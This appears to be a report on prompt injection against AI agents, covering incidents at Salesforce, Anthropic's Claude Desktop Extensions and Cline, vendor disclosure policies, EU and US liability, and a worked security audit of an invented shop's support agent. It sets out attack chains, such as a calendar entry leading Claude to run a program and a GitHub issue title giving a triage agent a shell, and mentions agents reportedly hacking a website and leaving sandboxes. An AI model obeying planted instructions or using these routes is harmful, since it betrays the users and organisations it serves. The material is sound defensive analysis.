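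In its public statement, Salesforce said it had released patches to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". An agent could still read a stranger's instructions in a form and try to follow them. Instructions already submitted would also stay in the customer's database. Noma therefore advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Customers can follow that advice, but Noma also told them to "sanitize" data from untrusted sources, which has the same weakness as AWS's advice to remove special characters.

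Seven months later, another security company, Capsule Security, used the same kind of public form to leak data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). This time Agentforce sent the data by email, so a list of trusted web addresses could not stop the leak. The researchers extracted several customer records with a single submission and found no limit on how many the agent would send.

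Salesforce changed its position after Capsule's report. It first acknowledged the injection but called the leak by email "configuration-specific", because customers could have turned on a setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions, according to a trade press report reposted on longform.social. Capsule objected. Salesforce later said that it had fixed the specific scenario and that human confirmation was now on by default for actions involving email, Claw Times reports. Salesforce could have made this the default from the start instead of leaving it to customers. People approve many bad requests, so the new default reduces the risk of a leak without removing it.

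### Claude Desktop Extensions: a calendar entry and a tool that runs code

In February 2026, a security company and Anthropic disagreed about whether a similar report described a flaw. Extensions for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for using Claude on a personal computer, are MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They run on the user's computer outside any sandbox and can read files, use stored credentials and execute commands.

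LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which Claude was connected to Google Calendar and to an extension that runs commands. A user asked Claude, in vague terms, to look at recent calendar events and deal with them. One event contained instructions to download and run a program, and Claude carried them out. LayerX hadn't hidden or disguised the instructions. Such an attack can do harm even if no data leaves the computer, because an attacker whose code is running there can do almost anything the user can.

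LayerX rated the flaw 10, the highest possible score, and said it affected 50 extensions with more than 10,000 active users. Fewer people were probably exposed to the attack, because it required a source of outside text, an extension able to run code, and settings that let Claude use that extension without asking.

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the company designs the product to withstand. It described the connection to local MCP servers as a development tool that works within the user's own environment, using servers and permissions the user has approved. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson said that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution with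 MCP servers as with any third-party software.

LayerX mainly objected that nothing stopped Claude from passing text from a low-risk source, such as a calendar, to a tool that can run code. It said this should never happen unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Roy Paz, who led the research, added that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but their makers don't regard themselves as responsible when an attacker abuses that access. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that specifies who protects each layer.

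LayerX and Anthropic largely agree on what happened. LayerX reported that no confirmation appeared, and Anthropic replied that the user must have turned confirmations off. They disagree about what the user agreed to by turning them off. A user who lets Claude run commands without asking has accepted that Claude may make mistakes while working on the user's tasks, but it is much less clear that the user has also agreed to let anyone who can add a calendar event choose the commands.

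Anthropic's comparison with third-party software has the same weakness. The extension in LayerX's test worked as its maker intended, and the harmful text came from the calendar. Anthropic later wrote that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data".

However, the user made two risky choices, and a ban on combining a calendar with local tools would break legitimate uses. For example, someone might want Claude to read tomorrow's appointments and run a script that prepares a folder for each. LayerX acknowledged that a fix could mean restricting the model's autonomy or redesigning how connectors trust one another. Its advice not to use MCP connectors on any system where security matters would also rule out many safe setups.

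Anthropic could have chosen a middle option, such as asking for confirmation whenever Claude wants to run a local command after reading outside text, even if the user has turned other prompts off. This would catch some attacks but not all. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on three coding agents that ask for approval before they run a command. The attacker made a comment appear to come from a project's maintainer, and the agent then told the user that the maintainer had supplied a fix. The paper concludes that users would probably approve the command because they would be relying on the agent's incorrect explanation.

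Anthropic trained the model that obeyed the calendar entry, built the program that connected the two tools, and ran the marketplace that supplied the extensions, but its reply addressed only the user's choices. Those choices may have been careless. Under Anthropic's constitution, though, Claude should treat instructions in tool results as information, and it didn't do so in this test.

In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic kept its position on local connectors and extended it to Cowork. It originally ran the connectors inside Cowork's virtual machine, where they were hard to audit, tended to break when the machine was updated, and couldn't work with local programs such as databases. Anthropic moved them out of the virtual machine and now treats them in both products "like any software a user might choose to install". Administrators decide which connectors to allow,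 if any.

This lets an administrator make the decision at a company with an IT department, an option Anthropic's February reply did not mention. People who use Claude Desktop on their own have no administrator, so they still have to decide for themselves. Anthropic also wrote in May that builders should screen results from connectors that use the network as rigorously as web pages, but it did not announce a fixed barrier between calendar text and local tools.

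### Cline: an agent that read public bug reports

Cline makes a coding agent for code editors and the command line. The agent at fault in this incident was a separate one that Cline had set up to sort its own bug reports. Cline's customers had no reason to know about this second agent, but the attack reached them through an ordinary software update.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added an agent on December 21, 2025, to sort new GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests. The agent ran on GitHub's automation service and used Claude to analyse each issue. Cline let it process issues from any GitHub user and gave it a command shell, so anyone with a free GitHub account could put instructions in an issue title and have the agent run commands.

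The sorting agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it could write only to issues. However, it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. GitHub keeps files in this cache to speed up later jobs, so an attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there for the release job to load. The release job held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A reviewer who checked only the agent's listed permissions would have missed this route.

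The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't respond. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an analysis of the incident, dates Khan's last unanswered email to February 7. It also attributes to an attacker an account with a name resembling GitHub's automation, which had opened and closed several test issues in Cline's repository by January 31. Somebody else may therefore have been exploring the flaw while Khan waited for a reply.

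Khan published the findings on February 9. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable automation and began replacing its credentials. It replaced those for two stores of editor extensions but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry developers use to install the command-line version. Cline checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the exposed token wasn't listed there and still worked.

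On February 17, someone used the token to publish an altered version of Cline, 2.3.0. The only functional change was an instruction to also install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on the developer's computer. Cline released a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. Khan denied testing the attack on Cline's repository and said the demonstration used a copy, according to a post collected by the AI Incident Database.

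Cline does not say how many people installed the altered version. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity, a company that monitors software supply chains, put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Some downloads may have been automated or repeated, so the number of people affected could be lower. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

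Cline described the harm as low. It compared every version published during the period with its source code, found no other unauthorised releases, and said that nobody had accessed user data. It also said that OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, posed no security risk. That understates the risk, because OpenClaw is itself an agent vulnerable to prompt injection. Developers who never started OpenClaw were probably safe, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

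Of the four companies, Cline was the most direct about its failings. It admitted it had not dealt with Khan's report and had failed to replace the token. It also wrote that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It did not blame Anthropic, whose model had followed the injected instructions. A more resistant model might have made the attack harder, but Cline had chosen to give the model a shell and let it read input from strangers.

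Its changes went well beyond prompt injection:

- It removed the sorting agent and decided that any future version would have read-only access and no shell.
- It stopped using the shared cache in any job that handles publishing credentials.
- It replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a particular job and version of the code.
- It now tests whether a revoked credential has really stopped working.
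- It began setting up a formal process for handling reports, with deadlines for replies.

The last change addresses the most avoidable failure. Cline took 39 days to start removing the vulnerable automation, although the removal itself took only half an hour.

### What vendors' disclosure policies cover

A company can ignore a report more easily if it has never said where to send reports or which flaws are "in scope", meaning that it accepts reports about them. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the published policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and tracked policy changes up to August 2025.

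| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor has no public way to report a flaw | 36% | 96 of 264 vendors |
| Vendor's policy mentions AI flaws | 18% | 48 of 264 vendors |
| Prompt injection is in scope | 71% | 10 of 14 mentions in policies |
| Flaws defined by a broken security goal are in scope | 91% | 29 of 32 mentions in policies |

The two lower rows count mentions in policies, not vendors. The 71% is based on only 14 mentions of prompt injection, and it would rise to 86% if two more of those policies accepted reports of it. The low number of mentions is more informative than the percentage, because it means that at most about 5% of the 264 vendors had stated whether they wanted such reports.

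The flaws in the bottom row are the closest to conventional security flaws. Policies describe them by their result, such as reading another customer's data or acting without authorisation, rather than by AI technique. A prompt injection can therefore also be one of these flaws. EchoLeak was a prompt injection that gave an outsider access to private data, and all nine mentions of data access in the policies were in scope. A researcher who describes what an attacker could steal may be taken more seriously than one who reports only that a model followed planted text.

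Of the vendors that excluded some AI flaws, eight said that such reports often show too little impact, and seven said that the behaviour was expected of the model. Five cited results that researchers couldn't reproduce, and two, including OpenAI, pointed out that some problems can't be patched. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting a report that a chatbot said something odd, but they are weaker for an agent, because the builder can usually reduce its access even when nobody can repair the model.

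Piao and colleagues found that at least 20 vendors updated their policies on AI flaws in 2024 and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, seven of them for the first time. The percentages are therefore probably out of date. They also describe what companies promise, which can differ from how they handle a particular report. Microsoft and Anthropic were both among the nine vendors the researchers classed as active supporters of AI security reports, yet Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and Anthropic turned down LayerX's report.

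Anthropic's response to another report that became public in July 2026 was harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, including tasks that read the user's email, documents and calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task. Manifold also objected that a setting in a web address could switch off approvals, though it knew of no way for an outsider to use this. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged both findings within a day in May and then closed both reports. Anthropic said that an earlier report already covered the fake click and "remains open pending a complete fix", and that only the extension itself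 could use the setting, for tasks the user had chosen to run unattended. By June 9, Anthropic had marked its internal report on the fix as resolved, but the code was unchanged in a version released on July 7, and the company had not responded publicly by July 14. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was still working on a fix or had accepted the risk. The attacker could choose only among prompts that Anthropic had written, so the remaining flaw was in the extension's code and a better model would not have fixed it.

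### The four incidents compared

| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | Claude Desktop Extensions | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Made public** | June 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| **Input** | Incoming email | Public web form | Calendar entry | Title of a public issue |
| **Who could write to it** | Anyone able to email the user | Any visitor to the website | Anyone able to add an event to the calendar | Any GitHub user |
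| **What the agent could reach** | Data the employee could open | Customer and sales records | Files, credentials and commands on the user's computer | A command shell and, through a shared cache, publishing credentials |
| **Exit** | Image request through a permitted Microsoft address | Expired domain on the approved list | None needed, because the code ran on the user's computer | Shared cache, then a stolen publishing token |
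| **Harm** | Data theft demonstrated, no known exploitation | Data theft demonstrated | Running an outsider's code demonstrated | Altered release, downloaded roughly 4,000 times |
| **Severity score** | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US database | 9.4 from Noma | 10 from LayerX | None in Cline's account |
| **Fix** | Microsoft repaired its servers | Salesforce recovered the domain and blocked unapproved addresses | None when LayerX published | Cline removed the agent and changed how it publishes software |
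| **Time from report to fix** | About four months | Six weeks | Anthropic declined to act | 39 days to remove the agent, 47 to revoke the last token |
| **Left to customers** | Nothing | Maintain the list and check old leads | Choose extensions and permissions carefully | Update Cline and remove OpenClaw |
| **Who accepted responsibility** | Microsoft, for the repair | Salesforce, for the exit | Nobody: Anthropic pointed to the user's choices | Cline, for the setup and the failed response |

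## What contracts and law say about who pays

A company can fix a flaw without accepting that it owes anyone money, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, and it can owe money for a loss it had no practical way to prevent. Suppose a retailer buys a customer service agent from a software company, which runs it on another company's model. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and replies. A stranger sends an email with a planted instruction, and the agent's reply includes another customer's name, home address and order history. The customer whose details were exposed could seek compensation from any of the three companies.

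### Duties, promises and liability

A security duty is work the law requires of a company, and a regulator may be able to fine a company that neglects it even if nobody lost anything. A contractual promise is something one party has agreed to do for another, and usually only the parties to the contract can enforce it. Liability for loss is an obligation to compensate someone. It often follows from a broken duty or promise, but some laws impose it on a company that was not careless.

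The customer has a contract with the retailer but probably none with the software company or the model provider. If the software company promised the retailer that the agent would show people only their own orders, the retailer can enforce that promise and the customer usually can't. The retailer also can't refuse the customer's claim on the grounds that its supplier agreed to cover such losses. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which writes that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators".

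### What a contract can settle

A contract mainly sets how the companies divide a loss among themselves. General business terms were often written before AI agents existed, so a team has to work out how each clause would apply to a prompt injection. The table lists the most important parts.

| Part of the terms | What to check | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Whether the security commitments cover data the agent sends out, or only break-ins to the supplier's systems | Nobody broke in, because the agent had permission to read the record and send the email |
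| Outputs | Who has to check what the model produces | The leak was in an output, so a clause that leaves outputs to the customer could leave the retailer with the loss |
| Third-party connectors | Whether the supplier answers for what a connector returns | The planted text may have arrived through an email connector that a fourth company supplied |
| Indemnity | Which claims by outsiders the supplier will pay for | An indemnity for copyright claims would not pay for a leaked address |
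| Liability cap | The most the supplier will pay, and whether data leaks have a separate limit | A low cap can make a valid claim hardly worth bringing |
| Prompt injection | Whether the terms include it, exclude it or leave it out | If they leave it out, the parties may argue over whether the leak was a security incident or a wrong answer |

A liability cap can leave the software company with most of its loss even if it proves that the model provider broke a promise in their contract. Suppose the company pays the provider €40,000 a year, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and the leak costs the company €500,000. The company can recover at most €40,000 from the provider, or 8% of the loss.

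A promise to prevent every injection would be worth little, because no supplier can keep it. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells banks a system for controlling agents, told Ana Maria Constantin (2026) in an interview for *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". His company assumes one will get through and limits what the agent can reach. A buyer does better to ask for promises that somebody can check, such as a month's notice before the model changes, a stated period for keeping logs, or an agent that can't email one customer's record to another customer's address.

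Frankfurt Kurnit adds that courts may look closely at a party that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled in practice. A software company that sets every permission and then assigns all the risk to the retailer should not assume that a court will enforce the clause.

### Security duties under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. In the retailer's case, that is the software company, which built the application. The company that trained the model has separate duties under the Act as the provider of a model. The retailer is a "deployer", a business that uses the system under its own authority.

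Article 15's cybersecurity provision requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by "exploiting system vulnerabilities", according to the official text as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address poisoned training data, confidentiality attacks, model flaws and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

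An email written to redirect an agent fits the article's general rule well, and arguably fits its phrase about inputs, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. The article doesn't require immunity, so a builder could comply by preventing some attacks, detecting others and limiting the effects of the rest, which is roughly what the security agencies recommend.

This requirement covers only high-risk systems, so most agents will fall outside it. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the requirement would probably cover the CV scorer that a candidate tricks with hidden text. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that tells shoppers where their parcels are, although a leak from that agent could hurt a customer just as much.

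Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. A retailer that bought a support agent and then used it to screen job applicants could become the provider without writing any code.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote parts of Article 25 in July but did not change the wording of Article 15. When a new company takes over as provider, the original provider must now cooperate with it, which includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", and giving access for testing. Susceptibility to injected instructions is a known failure mode, so the original provider would struggle to justify not disclosing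 it. But it can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A builder could use the agreement to get test results from a model provider, or advance notice of changes from a connector supplier. The requirement doesn't cover tools published under a free and open-source licence, such as a volunteer's free connector, but it does cover general-purpose models published that way.

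None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules, which include Articles 15 and 25, were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A team launching an agent now has at least a year before a regulator can enforce either article against it, but contracts signed this year may still be in force when the rules begin.

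The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, including software, adds a duty to report. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated, like EchoLeak, would not trigger that duty. The report doesn't compensate anyone, but it could be useful evidence in a later claim.

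### EU product liability

The European Union's AI Act sets duties, while its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

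The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which the original text gave. An agent put on the market in November 2026 falls under the older rules.

The directive pays only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
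- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The directive's list of damage does not include disclosure of data. The owner of family photographs may have a claim if an injected instruction makes a home assistant delete them, but has none under this directive if the assistant sends them to a stranger, unless a listed kind of damage follows, such as a diagnosed psychological injury. Most published attacks on agents aim to steal data, so the directive will help fewer victims of prompt injection than its coverage of software suggests.

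The owner of the deleted photographs would have to prove that the assistant was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable use, the products it is likely to connect to and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. An assistant that reads email will foreseeably read hostile email. A court might well decide that people are entitled to expect that a stranger's message can't erase their files without confirmation, but not that a model will never follow a planted instruction. The defect would then lie more in the assistant's permissions than in the model.

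The manufacturer can't reduce its liability under the directive by showing that a third party, such as the attacker, contributed to the damage. It does have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence will rarely help, since programmers have known about prompt injection since 2022, and the lack of a complete cure doesn't make the defect undiscoverable.

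A manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable if a defect comes from an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider that silently replaced a model with a weaker one could not escape liability by showing that the original wasn't defective. But an older model isn't defective merely because its successor resists injection better.

Proving a defect in a language model would be difficult for most people, and the directive makes this easier in several ways. Once the owner has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. When Article 15 of the AI Act takes effect, a breach of it could help some claimants,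 even though the AI Act doesn't provide for compensation. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the owner shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

The owner can claim from the application builder as the assistant's manufacturer, and also from the model provider if its component made the assistant defective. Each can be liable for the whole amount. The provider has a defence if the defect is attributable to the builder's design or to the builder's instructions to the provider. The provider will blame the permissions and the builder will blame the model, but the owner doesn't have to wait for them to settle the dispute. Whichever company pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law.

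A contract cannot exclude or cap what a manufacturer owes the injured person. However, a builder can agree not to pursue a small software supplier whose component was at fault, which might protect a three-person firm that makes connectors. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), about an OpenAI agent that, according to OpenAI, had hacked an Australian government website. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his reply. Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" such tools. He said that after companies announced that agents had broken loose, audit trails showed the agents doing what people had instructed them to do. He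 compared an agent to a hammer and said the person who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

Ferguson made these remarks in speech, and they are not a Commission rule or decision. They also fit prompt injection badly, because he was answering companies that blame the agent itself, and in the retailer's case nobody needs to do that. The retailer told the agent to answer email, the software company told it how, and a stranger told it to reveal an address. If whoever gave the instruction that caused the harm is responsible, then the stranger is responsible, and the customer may never identify them.

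Hennis goes beyond what Ferguson said, reading the remarks as also making a deploying organisation responsible for the systems and credentials it lets an agent use, for approving that access, and for supervision. This broader reading works better for prompt injection because responsibility depends on permissions, which the companies control, rather than on who wrote the last instruction.

In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need audit logs that show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced. These logs can look normal after an injection, so a company trying to prove that an outsider caused a leak will also need a record of the text the agent read.

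The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" conduct. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson has argued that to show unfairness, the agency must prove a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. The retailer's customer never saw the stranger's email, so they could not have avoided the leak. One leaked address may not be a substantial injury, but thousands might be. A deception case would depend on what the company had told people. In July, the FTC said in a proposed policy statement that distorting an AI system's answers for ideological ends may conflict with explicit or implicit claims about how well the system works. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertised an agent as safe for private data while knowing that a stranger's email could make it leak that data.

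Ferguson has been reluctant to hold toolmakers liable for what others do with their tools. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* quotes the agency's objection to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". A model provider might cite that decision in its defence. The comparison is imperfect because Rytr's critics feared that users would misuse the tool, whereas a prompt injection turns the tool against a user acting in good faith.

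The FTC's current investigation may clarify its position. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, and reportedly concerns controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and agents that operated outside their sandboxes. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October. Eleven days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*), but neither demand is a finding that anyone broke the law.

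### US courts and state law

Two US court cases are relevant, though neither involves a planted instruction. In the first, job applicants brought discrimination claims over a screening tool made by the software company Workday. PYMNTS reports that the court let the claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as the employers' agent, which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf. A vendor can therefore face a claim directly from the person harmed, even if that person dealt only with the vendor's customer. The court has not ruled that Workday is liable on that theory, and a lawyer would still have to persuade a court to extend it from hiring decisions to a leak.

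The second case concerns Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against it because Amazon had not authorised the access, and the users' permission was not enough. The case had gone to the Ninth Circuit appeals court by June. If the ruling stands and a planted instruction leads an agent to access another company's system, the agent's operator could face claims from that company as well as from its own users.

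Hacking law may be less useful against the businesses that run agents. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to extending liability to agents' actions, because it requires intentional access. A retailer whose agent follows an attacker's instructions did not intend the result. A case against the attacker, who did intend it, looks more promising if the attacker can be found.

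Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who built, altered or ran an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The retailer could not use that defense in California, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care or that another company was at fault.

### Claims after the retailer's leak

The customer's address, order history and name are now in a stranger's inbox. The table sets out the main claims that could follow.

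| Who claims from whom | Basis | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer from retailer | EU data protection law | A breach of the rules, damage, and a link between them | Whether the safeguards were adequate |
| Customer from builder or provider | EU product liability | A defect, a listed kind of damage, and a link | Disclosure alone is not a listed kind of damage |
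| Customer from any of the three | US negligence | A duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a resulting loss | Showing what reasonable care required, and a loss that courts recognise |
| Retailer from builder | Contract | A broken promise and a resulting loss | Terms that omit injection, and the cap |
| Builder from provider | Contract | A broken promise and a resulting loss | The provider may have promised nothing about resistance |

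In Europe, the customer's most promising claim is against the retailer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Product Liability Directive does not affect. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The retailer is the "controller" because it decided why and how to use the customer's data. If it broke the rules and damage followed, it is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event. That would be hard if it let an agent that reads strangers' emails access every order and never checked what the agent could send. Its case is better if it limited the agent to the records of whoever sent the email and a fault in the software company's code bypassed the limit.

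The software company that built the agent probably handles the data on the retailer's behalf, which makes it a "processor" under the GDPR. The customer could claim from it too, but only if it broke the duties that the law places on processors or went against the retailer's lawful instructions. The retailer could claim more directly under its contract with the software company. If the company had promised that the agent would disclose orders only to the person who placed them, the retailer would need to show the agent's reply, the promise and the cost. If the company had promised only "industry-standard security", the parties would have to argue over what the standard was.

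That standard is likely to rise. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry practice has settled. Several published guides already recommend limiting an agent's permissions and treating outside text as untrusted, so a builder that did neither would find it increasingly hard to call the leak unforeseeable. In a US negligence or product liability claim, the customer's lawyers could use those guides to argue that the agent had a defective design or inadequate safeguards.

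The customer's claim against **the model provider** is probably the weakest. The provider's model followed the planted text, but every current model sometimes does, so the customer would have to show more than that. If the provider knew that its model was unusually weak against instructions in email and published only a reassuring average, the customer could argue that it failed to warn. The customer could also point to a change of model made without notice. The provider would answer that it never chose to give the agent other people's orders, and a specific published warning would support that answer. The software company would face the same defense in a contract claim unless it had negotiated terms about test results or model changes.

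All of these claims depend on the records each company kept. Without the stranger's original message and the context in which the model read it, the companies may be unable to prove that an injection happened, and the leak will look like an ordinary mistake by the retailer's own system.

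## A pre-launch audit worked through on one product

This example uses an invented shop, with invented staff and figures. The shop sells lamps online, receives about 250 support emails a day, and wants an agent to answer most of them. Its two developers, Reyes and Lund, wrote the harness and rent a model from a large provider, so the shop is both the application builder and the deploying organisation. One outside company supplies the email connector, and another processes card payments.

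In the first design, the agent reads customers' emails and attachments, help-centre articles, order records and web search results. It can send email to any address and issue refunds of up to $200 each without approval, with no limit on the total. About 3,000 recent orders qualify for a refund, so a planted instruction could cost the shop up to $600,000. Most of the money would go back to other customers' cards, not to the attacker, but the shop would have to try to recover it. The agent could also email any customer's address and order history to a stranger.

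The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a scenario with a similar product. A support agent sorts tickets and looks up account details, and the organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on earlier permission checks, the attacker can use its account tools and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The lamp shop's harness should therefore check permissions for every request, not just when the agent starts.

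### Listing the inputs and deciding which to keep

The design document lists four sources, but Reyes's inventory has nine rows because different people can write to different parts of each source. For each row, Reyes asks the usual four questions about writers, free text, processing and review.

| Input | Writers | Free text? | Party in control | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails, including quoted messages | Anyone who has the support address | Yes | Application builder | Keep, but limit what the agent can reach |
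| Attached photos | The sender, or whoever made the image | Yes, inside the image | Application builder | Have a separate model return one of four labels |
| Other attachments | The sender, or whoever wrote the file | Yes | Application builder | Remove, and have staff open them |
| Help-centre articles | 12 employees | Yes | Deploying organisation | Keep only versions the editor has approved |
| Comments under articles | Any visitor to the site | Yes | Deploying organisation | Remove |
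| Order dates, prices, product codes and delivery status | The shop's own software | No | Application builder | Keep |
| Names, gift messages and delivery notes in orders | Customers, couriers and staff | Yes | Application builder | Remove |
| Web search results | Anyone with a website | Yes | Application builder | Remove |
| Tool descriptions and error messages | The email and payment companies | Yes | Connector suppliers | Replace with text and codes the shop wrote |

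**Web search** was the easiest input to give up. Lund read 200 old support emails and found four that needed it, mostly questions about courier delays. Staff will answer such emails instead, because the search tool would have let in text from any website and its queries could have carried customer data out.

The help-centre search returned each article and the comments below it as one block of text. Nobody had planned to include the comments, and Reyes noticed them only in the logs. Another unexpected source was the customer's name, which the harness had been inserting into the shop's own instructions so that the agent could greet people. This gave the customer's text the same authority as the shop's. Now ordinary code adds the greeting after the model has written the reply.

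Customers send photos to show that a lamp arrived broken. A separate model with no tools labels each photo "damaged", "undamaged", "wrong item" or "unclear", and the harness rejects any other output. Text in the photo could still produce a false label, but it can't give the support agent a new task.

The help-centre articles need care, even though their subject is harmless, because an instruction in one could affect replies to hundreds of customers. Any of 12 employees can edit an article, so the agent receives only the latest version that Walsh, the help-centre editor, has approved.

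The model provider controls none of these inputs. Reyes still asks it for the results of prompt injection attacks through email and images, including results after repeated attempts, and arranges to stay on a fixed model version.

### Reducing a permission and closing an exit

In the first design, text from any source could trigger any tool, because all the text went into one context with every tool available. Removing five sources of outside text doesn't change what the remaining ones could do, so an email from a stranger could still trigger a search of all the shop's orders.

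The shop therefore removes the agent's order search. For each email, the harness finds the orders linked to the sender's address and gives the agent only their dates, prices, product codes and delivery status. Because senders can forge an address, staff handle any message that fails the mail server's checks. Emails from an attacker who has broken into a customer's mailbox would pass those checks, so the agent never receives home addresses or payment details. The harness clears the context after every email.

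The agent also no longer chooses where to send its reply. It writes the text, and the harness sends it to the address the message came from, in plain text and with links only to the help centre. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar restriction, allowing outbound email only to approved recipients. Even if the sender is the attacker, other customers are protected because the agent has nobody else's order data when it writes the reply.

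The shop keeps refunds but reduces the permission. The agent can request one, and ordinary code decides what happens next:

- The order must belong to the sender, be less than 60 days old and have no earlier refund.
- The code pays refunds of up to $40 automatically, to the original card.
- Haddad, the finance manager, approves anything between $40 and $200.
- Automatic refunds stop for the day when they reach a total of $400.

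These rules follow advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to classify an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

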